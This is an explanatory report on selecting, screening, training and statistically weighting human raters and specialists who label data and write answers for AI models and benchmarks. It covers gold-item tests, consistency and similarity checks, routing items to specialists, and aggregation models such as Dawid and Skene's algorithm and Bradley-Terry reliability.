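| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Experts | Workplace skills shown in a conversation | 0.45–0.64 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Computer science students | Overall quality of chatbot answers | 0.38–0.48 |
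| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians | Whether an answer met a medical criterion | about 0.38 |

The tasks and the versions of kappa differ too much for an exact ranking, but neither professional credentials nor a yes-or-no format guarantees agreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas had language models classify HealthBench's criteria, the models labelled about 70% as requiring a value judgement rather than a check of facts or procedure. Disagreement was slightly higher on criteria with more evaluative wording.

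### Answers that specialists write for benchmarks

Specialists also write questions and official answers for tests of AI models. The clearest evidence that this work needs specialisation comes from GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in a question's subject chose the official answer 65% of the time. Skilled people with similar training in other subjects chose it 34% of the time, despite spending more than half an hour on each question with full access to the web.

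Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The outsiders were highly qualified and motivated and had a search engine, but they scored only nine points more than that, so a physicist with a PhD would be a poor choice to check the chemistry answers.

Rein and colleagues rewarded question writers for questions that specialists could answer but outsiders could not, so the design exaggerates how large the gap between the two groups would be on ordinary questions. Even after leaving out clear mistakes that the specialists recognised in hindsight, they matched the official answer only 74% of the time, so a developer should check a single specialist's answer to such questions before accepting it.

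Humanity's Last Exam shows that answers written by specialists can contain many errors when checking is too light. Specialists from many disciplines wrote its questions, and a question qualified only if the leading models of the time got it wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The benchmark's makers later reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They have since released a refined version.

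Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions whose official answers are wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and models answer 80% of the other 950 correctly. Keeping only the questions on which models disagree with the official answer leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of official answers that are wrong rises from 5% to about 21%. A second specialist who answers each question without seeing the official answer could catch many of these errors.

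Specialists often fail to meet the grading criteria that other specialists write. When physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases in ClinConsensus, a separate group of physicians judged that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. The score alone doesn't show whether the criteria combine more knowledge than any one physician has or require details that a busy physician would sensibly leave out.

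Models now do better than physicians on some of these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians could improve the answers of September 2024 models on HealthBench by editing them. By April 2025, newer models outscored physicians without any help. In 2026, OpenAI reported the same result against physicians with unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A physician's unaided answer is therefore a poor reference standard for the newest models, but specialists can still be useful as raters, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write.

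### Which roles call for expertise

Whether a developer needs specialists depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have when their judgements shape a language model:

| Role | What the rater does | Whom to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Judges as the developer would, on cases the developer has no time for | People who reproduce the developer's judgements |
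| Evidence | Helps establish a fact, or what a community believes | Specialists for difficult facts, a representative sample for a community's beliefs |
| Authority | Helps decide how the model should behave, on behalf of the public | A random or representative group |

Expertise is essential only in part of the second role. A rater who extends the developer's judgement may need some knowledge to understand an answer, but a psychiatrist with firm views could be worse at applying that judgement than a lay person who follows the instructions. The developer can test such raters with gold items and overrule them when they disagree with the developer.

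Specialists who supply evidence deserve more independence, because the developer hires them for knowledge it lacks. If three toxicologists say that a dose is dangerous, the developer has reason to change the model even if the dose looked safe. This assumes that the specialists know the answer. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, so a psychiatrist's rating is weak evidence about whether a particular answer would prevent a suicide.

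Coyne argues that a representative group of raters can have some right to settle how a model behaves, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. On this view, that right comes from whom the raters represent rather than what they know, so three psychiatrists, however senior, have no special right to decide for the public how cautious a chatbot should be. Such a group also shouldn't be judged by how much its members agree, because people who represent a divided public should disagree.

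Coyne mainly recommends separating the parts of a rating task and choosing raters for each. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped taking their antipsychotic medication. A psychiatrist or pharmacist can supply evidence about the risks of stopping suddenly. Any careful rater can check whether the answer reminds the user that it comes from an AI. Raters A and C disagreed about whether every answer must include that reminder. The developer can settle this by writing a policy for raters to extend or by giving a representative group of the public the authority to decide.

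## Choosing and training raters: what tests of these methods show

A developer who knows what kind of rater a task needs still has to choose individuals. It can judge them by their credentials, their record on earlier jobs or their score on a test. It can also spend money on better instructions or software to make the task easier.

### Track records

Studies of professionals give little support for choosing people by seniority or reputation. Online platforms offer another credential, the share of a worker's past tasks that customers approved. For *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues recruited 708 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to outline surgical instruments in video frames. They required an approval rate of 98% and more than 5,000 completed tasks, whereas researchers usually ask for 95% and 100 tasks. About 20% of the resulting images were still spam, meaning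 deliberately poor work submitted to collect the pay.

Workers at four annotation companies outlined the same images and produced no spam. Each company also delivered more than twice the proportion of images without a severe error, such as a missed instrument, and the companies' median price was 61% lower. These results don't prove that the companies hired more skilful people, because they employ their raters directly, in shared offices and small teams with an experienced checker, which makes it harder to get paid for careless work.

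Testing people on the task is more direct, but the gains can be modest. In *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, researchers chose people by their scores on screening tests, then measured how accurately groups of them matched faces on a realistic task. Choosing people this way improved accuracy modestly, and pooling several people's answers improved it further.

### How many gold items a test needs

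A developer can measure a rater's accuracy with gold items, but the score depends partly on luck. For two raters with true accuracies p₁ and p₂ who each label n gold items, the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With 50 items, the 15-point gap between a rater who scores 90% and one who scores 75% has a standard error of 7.4 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. With 100 items, the standard error falls to 5.3 points and the gap is nearly three standard errors. If the raters score 90% and 85%, it takes about 350 items for the gap to reach two standard errors.

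Fifty items are usually enough to pick the better of two such people, but they may not be enough to screen a large pool. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 are 90% accurate and 900 are 75% accurate, and that the pass mark is 84%:

| Test | 90% raters who pass | 75% raters who pass | Share of those passing who are 75% raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gold items | 94 of 100 | 82 of 900 | 47% |
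| 100 gold items | 98 of 100 | 19 of 900 | 16% |
| 50 gold items, then another 50 for those who pass | 89 of 100 | 8 of 900 | 8% |

With 50 items, nearly half of the people who pass are the weaker raters, because so many of them applied. The two-stage test removes most of them and requires about 59,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for the single long test, but it also rejects 11 of the 100 good raters.

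The mix of gold items matters as well as the number. If only 10% of chatbot answers are harmful, a random set of 100 gold items contains about ten harmful ones, which is too few to measure how often a rater catches harm. The developer should include a higher share of harmful answers than raters will see in real work, and score raters separately on harmful and harmless answers.

Specialists cost more to test. At ten labels an hour, labelling 100 gold items costs $1,500 for a specialist paid $150 an hour and $200 for a rater paid $20. The $1,500 is a large overhead if the developer needs only a few hundred labels from each specialist.

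### A two-minute screening test

Gold items are harder to write for emotions, which have no independently known answer. Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing Your Annotator*, tried to avoid this problem by testing raters on something simpler. Raters turned a mouse wheel to track changes in the brightness of a green screen for one minute, then changes in the pitch of a tone for another minute. Afterwards they used the same wheel to record how engaged a player seemed in 30 one-minute videos of shooting games.

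The researchers called a rater reliable if their line moved in the same direction as the reference more than half the time. For the videos, the reference was the median line of the other raters in the same group. The short test correctly predicted whether a person would be reliable on the videos in 16 of 20 cases (80%).

This result is weaker than it looks. Ten of the raters were researchers and students at the University of Malta, and ten were crowd workers. All ten crowd workers failed both the test and the video task. The test correctly classified only six of the ten university raters, rejecting three who later labelled reliably and passing one who did not. Simply assuming that every university rater was reliable and every crowd worker unreliable would have been correct for 19 of the 20 raters.

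That doesn't show that choosing raters by credentials works either. The university raters all used the same equipment in the same room, with a researcher there to answer questions. The crowd workers were scored against a reference that came from other crowd workers, so a careful person in a careless group could have looked unreliable. A better trial would put both groups in the same conditions, score them against the same reference, and check whether the test identifies the better raters within each group.

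### Repeating items to test consistency

A developer without gold items can show raters some of the same items twice to see how often their labels change. As with disagreements between two raters, these changes limit accuracy. Someone who changes 20% of their yes-or-no labels can't average more than 90% accuracy across the two rounds, though labels that stay the same can still be wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in one preference dataset who gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their first answer. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

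They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That would be enough to identify a rater who answers at random on a detailed scale, but too few for fine distinctions. If a rater gives the same yes-or-no label on 16 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. The 100 repeats in their costed example would reduce it to about eight percentage points.

They also looked for traits that could replace this test, but education, age, income, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A recruiter therefore couldn't have used a questionnaire about these traits to find the more consistent raters. However, they measured consistency here by how much a person's harm ratings varied within a theme, not by repeating items.

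### Similarity to other raters

Raters who know the answers tend to agree with one another, while those who don't can be wrong in different ways. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used this pattern to identify accurate people without knowing the correct answers.

Suppose that a rater with accuracy pᵢ and a comparison rater with accuracy p make independent errors on yes-or-no items. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected agreement is

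pᵢp + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

If the comparison rater is 75% accurate, a 90% accurate rater will agree with that person on 70% of items, and another 75% accurate rater will agree on 62.5%. The more accurate rater agrees more often whenever the comparison rater is right more than half the time. In practice, nobody knows how accurate any one comparison rater is, so Kurvers and colleagues averaged each person's agreement with everyone else in the group.

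They tested this on four existing datasets with independent answers, such as whether a patient turned out to have cancer:

| Task | Raters | Items | Correlation between similarity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts of political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
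| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Kurvers and colleagues then chose people by how similar their decisions on some items were to other people's, and measured their accuracy on other items. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out people who were clearly better than average. The correlations between similarity and accuracy are much stronger than those researchers have found between professionals' experience and accuracy. The radiologists and dermatologists were compared with members of their own profession.

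The method has three main weaknesses. It picks the wrong people if raters are right less than half the time on average. It misses people who can solve items that most raters get wrong, because their correct answers put them in the minority. It can also fail when one group of raters shares a mistake that another group avoids.

The last problem matters most when a developer mixes specialists with other raters. Suppose seven generalists follow an outdated guideline that makes them wrong on the same 20% of yes-or-no items, while three specialists get every item right. On average, each generalist agrees with the other nine raters 93% of the time, and each specialist only 84%. A developer who screened out the raters with the lowest agreement would reject the three specialists, even though the group's average accuracy is 86%.

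Agreement rates can also fail to reveal a careless rater when one label is rare. Suppose again that 10% of answers are harmful, and that the other raters are 90% accurate on both harmful and harmless answers. Someone who marks everything "fine" without reading it will agree with each of them 82% of the time, exactly as often as they agree with one another. Gold items would expose this person if they included enough harmful answers.

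### How developers have screened raters

OpenAI screened the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, a 2022 version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. It favoured applicants who agreed with its own researchers about which answers were better and who could spot sensitive content. It also recruited a comparison group without screening them. The screened raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time and the unscreened raters about 77%, so screening did not increase agreement among raters. It may still have served its purpose of selecting people who shared the researchers' standards.

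Anthropic mostly did not filter its crowd workers by agreement when it collected data to train an early helpful and harmless assistant. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed poorly with the crowd workers on average. The researchers also found that this agreement was not a reliable sign of a conversation's overall quality.

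Some more recent disclosures cover raters' credentials, such as the degrees and work experience that HelpSteer3-Preference required. These credentials don't measure how accurate the raters were, so scores on gold items would be more informative.

### What filtering can cost

Keeping only labels on which people agree can remove examples that a model needs. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets, each with 2,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that several people had compared. The first set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, the second those with the lowest, the third a range of agreement levels, and the fourth a random selection. The reward model trained on the range was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the worst.

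High-agreement pairs are often easy because one summary is plainly bad. A model that sees only these may learn to avoid obvious faults without learning what separates a good summary from a very good one. But the mixed set wasn't better in every respect. The table shows how closely the models' scores matched experts' ratings of other summaries, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking:

| Quality | Model trained on a range of agreement | Model trained on the highest agreement |
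|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Factual consistency | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A developer who cares most about factual errors would therefore have done better with the high-agreement pairs. The experiment covered only summaries, and it filtered comparisons rather than raters. It gives developers a reason to keep some disputed items, but it doesn't show that they should keep careless raters.

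Filtering raters can also shift labels in one direction. Detailed results from Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that filtering reversed about 11% of harm verdicts, fewer than the 18.6% they report. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to add the two results together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

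Even 11% is probably too high for ordinary data. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each prompt was on a scale from 0 to 100. The study deliberately included many borderline prompts, where a small change in the ratings can reverse the verdict. One prompt was a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm.

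It is also unclear whether the filter removed bad raters. Ghafouri and colleagues counted raters as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme, such as privacy, compared with their ratings overall. By that measure, someone who treats every privacy question as dangerous could look more consistent than someone who judges each one on its details. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, so removing the other half would make the labels stricter. Whether stricter labels would be better is unknown, because there were no correct answers to check them against. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model.

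Selecting raters by background can also shift labels. Li and colleagues found that more educated raters tended to see less harm in the prompts, while people who had experienced more toxicity online tended to see more. All the personal traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but a developer who requires a degree for a harm-rating job may still get slightly more lenient labels without getting more accurate ones. A developer can also keep every rater and give some raters' labels more weight than others'.

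### Example images work better than longer text

Improving the instructions can help more than hiring senior people to check the work. In Rädsch (2022), *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, 156 company workers and 708 crowd workers labelled 14,040 images using instructions with different amounts of detail. Adding example images substantially improved the labels, but adding text alone did not.

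The later study of annotation companies compared better instructions with review by experienced staff. The shortest instructions had 168 words, a longer version had 446, and the fullest had 961 plus pictures, including rare cases. At each company, experienced quality-assurance workers checked every outline and corrected those they thought needed it.

The review made little difference. With either of the longer sets of instructions, it left median quality unchanged at two of the four companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. The reviewers removed a few severe errors but left most in place. Rädsch and colleagues found that better instructions improved the labels more than review did. However, the raters knew that someone would check their work, which may have made them more careful, so a company that abolished review might see quality fall.

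To write good examples, the developer must know which cases will confuse people, but may not notice them. *In Search of Ambiguity* describes a method in which crowd workers look for ambiguous cases and the person who commissioned the labels decides how to label each one. Software then adds these decisions to the instructions as examples of what to select and what not to select. If a specialist makes these decisions, every rater can use the specialist's judgement, even though the specialist has labelled only a handful of items.

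Short training can also replace years of study if the task is narrow enough. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* cites an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which three hours of training made South Korean students about as accurate as experts at recognising red blood cells infected with malaria. The students only had to recognise one kind of cell, which takes far less knowledge than treating malaria.

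### Feedback and software suggestions

Raters can also learn on the job if someone tells them what they are doing wrong. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues at IBM, 2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote test conversations with a chatbot that answers from documents. One group worked for IBM and talked directly to the researchers. The other worked for an outside company and exchanged all questions and feedback through its representative.

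The IBM group wrote better conversations than the outside raters, but fewer and less varied ones. Direct feedback may explain the higher quality, but so may the way the raters were paid. IBM paid its own raters by the hour and the outside raters by the task, which rewards speed, and the IBM group spent more time on the work.

Software can supply some of the missing knowledge while people label. In *Assisted Data Annotation for Business Process Information Extraction from Textual Documents*, Neuberger, van der Aa and colleagues (2024) asked people to mark the steps, participants and decisions in short descriptions of business processes, and then the relations between them. Each person worked with and without suggestions from a machine learning system. The suggestions raised average F1 by 0.14 for the marked items and 0.22 for the relations, and reduced reported mental effort by about a third.

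Without suggestions, 18 novices did significantly worse than ten people with at least a year's experience of drawing process diagrams. With suggestions, the difference was no longer significant, and the novices' average scores were at least as high as the experienced group's. Neuberger and colleagues conclude that assistance can close the gap.

The evidence for this is limited, because a test on 28 people can easily miss a real difference. Neuberger and colleagues also showed people a diagram of what they had marked so far. The diagram didn't improve labels on average, yet the difference between novices and experienced people wasn't significant in that condition either. When people had both the diagram and the suggestions, the novices' average was again slightly lower. The safer conclusion is that the suggestions helped people in general and may have helped novices more.

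People using suggestions also did better than the software alone, so they were not accepting everything it proposed. Still, showing every rater the same suggestion may lead them all to make the same mistake, which a later vote can't correct. As a precaution, a developer can have some raters label a sample of items without suggestions and compare the results.

### Sending only some items to specialists

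A developer can use both ordinary raters and specialists on the same job by routing items between them. Ordinary raters label everything first, and specialists see only the items that look difficult or that the ordinary raters disagree on. The developer can also send specialists the items on which raters report low confidence, although this misses mistakes that raters are confident about.

In the hate-speech study by Hakimi and colleagues, routing would have cut the number of comments the specialist had to judge by about two-thirds. The saving in hours may be smaller, because disputed comments may take longer to judge. Gooding and Mansoor suggest going further by having software label the easy comparisons while people concentrate on the hard ones, but they did not measure how much work this would save.

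The likely savings depend on the kind of mistakes ordinary raters make. The table uses the invented figures from the discussion of voting, where a label costs $2 from an ordinary rater who is right 75% of the time and $15 from a specialist who is right 90% of the time. In the last column, 15% of the items mislead ordinary raters but not the specialist.

| Method | Independent errors | 15% misleading items |
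|---|---|---|
| Specialist labels everything | 90.0% for $15.00 | 90.0% for $15.00 |
| Five ordinary raters vote | 89.6% for $10.00 | 83.4% for $10.00 |
| Two ordinary raters, specialist if they disagree | 90.0% for $9.63 | 85.5% for $7.92 |
| Three ordinary raters, specialist unless all agree | 92.8% for $14.44 | 87.6% for $11.89 |

If raters' errors are independent, routing with two ordinary raters and an occasional specialist matches the specialist's accuracy for 36% less money, but five ordinary raters voting are almost as accurate for a similar price. If some items are misleading, routing is both cheaper and more accurate than five ordinary votes.

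Routing still can't match the specialist's 90% on the misleading items. The three ordinary raters all choose the same wrong answer on 55% of them, so the developer treats these as easy cases and doesn't send them to the specialist. To find such errors, the developer has to send the specialist a random sample of the items on which all three raters agreed. If the specialist often disagrees with them, the developer should also route by subject, for example by sending every question about drug doses to a pharmacist.

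The calculation also assumes that specialists are as accurate on disputed items as on any others. But people often disagree because an item is hard for everyone, or because it has no right answer. In the summary data that Gooding and Mansoor used, 22 people split evenly between two versions of a question about a road trip. A developer could pay a specialist to break that tie, but would get only one more opinion.

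## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A developer who has labels from both specialists and ordinary raters can give some raters' votes more weight than others'. The log-odds rule gives the best weights if the developer already knows how accurate each rater is. Without gold items, the developer has to estimate accuracy from the labels themselves, which is possible because accurate raters tend to agree with one another.

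### Accuracy without known answers

Suppose that three raters label the same yes-or-no items and make independent errors. Suppose also that their errors are balanced, so each rater is equally accurate on items whose true answer is "yes" and on those whose true answer is "no". For a rater with accuracy p, let q = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. As in Kurvers and colleagues' similarity method, the expected agreement between raters 1 and 2 is

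a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + q₁q₂) / 2

and therefore

2a₁₂ − 1 = q₁q₂

The developer can count how often two raters agree. With only two raters, this gives one equation for two unknowns. A third rater brings the total to three equations and three unknowns, and combining them gives

q₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose a developer has no known answers and wants to work out three raters' accuracies from how often they agree. Rater 1, a specialist, agrees with each of two ordinary raters on 70% of items, and those two agree with each other on 62.5%. Then q₁² = 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.64, so q₁ is 0.8 and the specialist's accuracy is 90%. For each of the others, q is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so their accuracy is 75%.

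The same agreement rates would occur if the three raters were 10%, 25% and 25% accurate, so the developer has to assume that most raters do better than chance. The estimates also need a lot of data. With 200 shared items, the 62.5% agreement rate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. A change of one standard error in that rate alone could move the specialist's estimated accuracy as low as 85% or as high as 97%.

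### How shared errors demote a specialist

Now suppose the two ordinary raters are still 75% accurate but make many of the same mistakes, so they agree with each other on 90% of items. Their agreement with the specialist stays at 70%. The formula gives q₁² = 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, so it estimates the specialist's accuracy at 72% and the ordinary raters' at 95%. Under the log-odds rule, each ordinary rater would get three times the specialist's weight.

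With these weights, the ordinary raters decide every item they agree on, and the specialist decides only the 10% they split on. The final labels are 79% accurate, the same as with an equal vote. The specialist's labels alone would have been 90% accurate.

Much less overlap than this can reverse the ranking. Dividing one equation by another shows that the specialist ranks above rater 2 only if the specialist agrees with rater 3 more often than rater 2 does. In this example, the specialist ranks last once the ordinary raters agree with each other on more than 70% of items, which is only 7.5 percentage points above the rate expected if their errors were independent.

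Like choosing raters by similarity, weighting them by agreement therefore gives less weight to specialists when most raters share a mistake that the specialists avoid. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) warns of the same problem in medical testing, where clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients, which can make a colleague who doesn't share their errors look less skilful.

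With three raters, the developer can't detect the problem, because three unknowns can always be made to fit three agreement rates. Four raters give six agreement rates for four unknowns, which leaves room for a check. If all errors are independent, then

(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) = (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1)

because both sides equal q₁q₂q₃q₄. Suppose that the developer adds a second specialist who is also 90% accurate and makes independent errors. The specialists, raters 1 and 2, agree on 82% of items, the ordinary raters on 90%, and each mixed pair on 70%. The left side is 0.51 and the right side 0.16, so some of the errors can't be independent.

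The check doesn't show which pair shares its mistakes. The same figures would arise if the ordinary raters were independent and 95% accurate, while the specialists were 72% accurate and shared errors. Fifty gold items would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases, because each ordinary rater would get about 38 right if the ordinary raters share errors and about 47 if the specialists do.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

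Real errors are often unbalanced, and many tasks have more than two labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a method that handles both. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each possible label to items of each true kind. When there are only two labels, two figures per rater are enough. These three raters are invented:

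| Rater | Harmful answers marked "harmful" | Fine answers marked "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 80% | 5% |
| B, easily alarmed | 90% | 30% |
| C, marks everything "fine" | 0% | 0% |

The developer knows neither the matrices nor the true labels, so the algorithm alternates between estimating one and estimating the other:

1. Start with the votes. If two of three raters mark an answer as harmful, give it a 67% probability of being harmful.
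2. Estimate each rater's matrix from these probabilities. If the probabilities of harm add up to 40 across all the answers that A labelled, and to 32 across those that A marked as harmful, then A catches 32/40, or 80%, of harmful answers.
3. Average the probabilities to estimate how common harmful answers are.
4. Use the matrices and Bayes' theorem to calculate a new probability for each answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the figures stop changing.

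Step 4 works as follows. Suppose that 10% of answers are harmful, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. If A and B mark an answer as harmful and C marks it as fine, the odds become

1/9 × 80/5 × 90/30 × 100/100 = 5.3

which is a probability of 84%. If only B marks it as harmful, the probability is 7%. C's label multiplies the odds by 1 and so has no effect. A confusion matrix can therefore expose a careless rater whom simple agreement rates miss.

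Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Each round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best, depending on where it starts. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, so the shared mistakes that counted against the specialist above can also distort its estimates.

Walter and Irwig applied the same model to three experienced readers who had checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs:

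| Reader | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Reader 2 looks the least accurate, having reported thickening in 59 men whom neither colleague flagged, compared with 23 for reader 1 and 21 for reader 3. But only about 5.4% of the men had the condition, so the estimated rates of missed cases have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig add that reader 2 may have used different criteria, and that shared errors between readers 1 and 3 could also explain the results.

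More detailed labels make the estimates less stable because the algorithm must estimate more error rates for each rater. In Dawid and Skene's data, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Each anaesthetist's matrix had 12 separate error rates, so the algorithm had to estimate 60 in total.

### Difficult items and narrow expertise

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each item. In their model, the probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

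1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the rater's skill and β is how easy the item is. With β = 1, a rater with skill 1 is right 73% of the time and one with skill 2 is right 88% of the time. On a much harder item, with β = 0.2, the two are right 55% and 60% of the time, so the choice of rater hardly matters.

Whitehill and colleagues tested their model on simulated labels from 50 raters for 1,000 images, half of them hard. All raters labelled the easy images correctly, while strong raters were right on 95% of the hard images and weak raters on 54%. Their model mislabelled 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for a majority vote.

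According to the study, strong raters outnumbered weak ones by 25 to 1, but a majority vote would then have made almost no errors. The reported figures fit the reverse ratio, which would mean that about two of the 50 raters were strong. If so, a developer who could identify one of the strong raters and used that person's labels alone would have mislabelled only 2.5% of images.

The gain was similar on real labels. Twenty crowd workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, a distinction that depends on a muscle around the eyes. The model matched the labels of two certified experts on 125 photographs, and a majority vote matched them on 115.

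The model can represent hard items but not misleading ones that most competent people get wrong, because its formula always gives a rater with positive skill at least a 50% chance of labelling an item correctly.

Other models let a rater's skill depend on the subject. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, describe each rater by competence, expertise and bias, so their model can find groups of raters with different knowledge. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, let a rater's accuracy vary with the item.

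In an invented example, a cardiologist is right on 95% of heart questions and 70% of skin questions, while a dermatologist is right on 70% of heart questions and 95% of skin questions. With equal numbers of each kind of question, both average 82.5%, so a method with one weight per person gives them equal votes. If coin tosses settle their disagreements, the final labels are also 82.5% accurate. Separate weights for each subject would let the developer follow the cardiologist on heart questions and the dermatologist on skin questions, raising accuracy to 95%. The developer needs enough labels from each rater in each subject to estimate those weights.

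*Learning from multiple annotators for medical image segmentation* (Zhang, Tanno and colleagues, 2023) estimates a confusion matrix for each rater at every pixel. Earlier methods estimated reliability separately for each image, which requires several raters per image. Zhang and colleagues train one network across all the images, so it can learn a rater's typical errors even if each image has only one rater's outline. Their method still assumes that raters err independently.

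### Reliability in preference data

Preference data need a different model because raters choose between answers instead of assigning each one a category. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that raters are more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer when the gap is large. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a version with a reliability parameter for each rater. The probability that rater j prefers answer A to answer B is

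1 / (1 + e^(−βⱼ(r_A − r_B)))

Here βⱼ is the rater's reliability, not the ease of an item as in Whitehill and colleagues' formula. If A scores one point higher than B, a rater with β = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 only 55%. With β = 0, the choice does not depend on the scores. Only the relative values of β are meaningful, because doubling every rater's β and halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

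A low β means that a rater's choices don't follow the scores that best fit everyone's choices. The cause may be carelessness, ignorance of the subject or different values, and the number alone can't distinguish them. Two simple tests should help:

| Reason for a low β | The same pair of answers, shown again | A pair in which one answer contains a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The choice often changes | The rater often misses the error |
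| Ignorance | The choice may stay the same, for example if the rater always picks the longer answer | The rater misses errors that take knowledge to spot |
| Different values | The choice usually stays the same | The rater usually notices the error |

Reducing a careless rater's weight removes noise, but reducing the weight of a rater with different values makes the scores reflect the majority's values more strongly. The psychiatrist who marked down 92% of answers on principle would probably have looked unreliable next to two colleagues who applied a different standard.

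Liu and colleagues also point out that one β per rater is restrictive, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others. Some newer models let β vary with the context or the rater's background. Others estimate separate scores for different people or groups. The developer still has to decide whether the scores should describe the average rater, a particular group or each individual.

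### Tests on language models

#### Re-estimating preference labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's algorithm to preference data. Its method, RGPO, treats each vote as one of three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are tied. RGPO drops comparisons the algorithm classifies as ties and gives the others more influence in training when reliable raters agree on them.

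They tested RGPO on real raters using MultiPref, the dataset that combines specialist and ordinary labels. It contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. The researchers trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows how often an automated judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, after a correction for length. "Equal votes" means that every rater counted the same:

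| Training method | Llama, equal votes | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, equal votes | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |

The average gain is 2.6 points. On a second benchmark with harder questions, RGPO improved four of the six results and lowered two, for an average gain of about one point.

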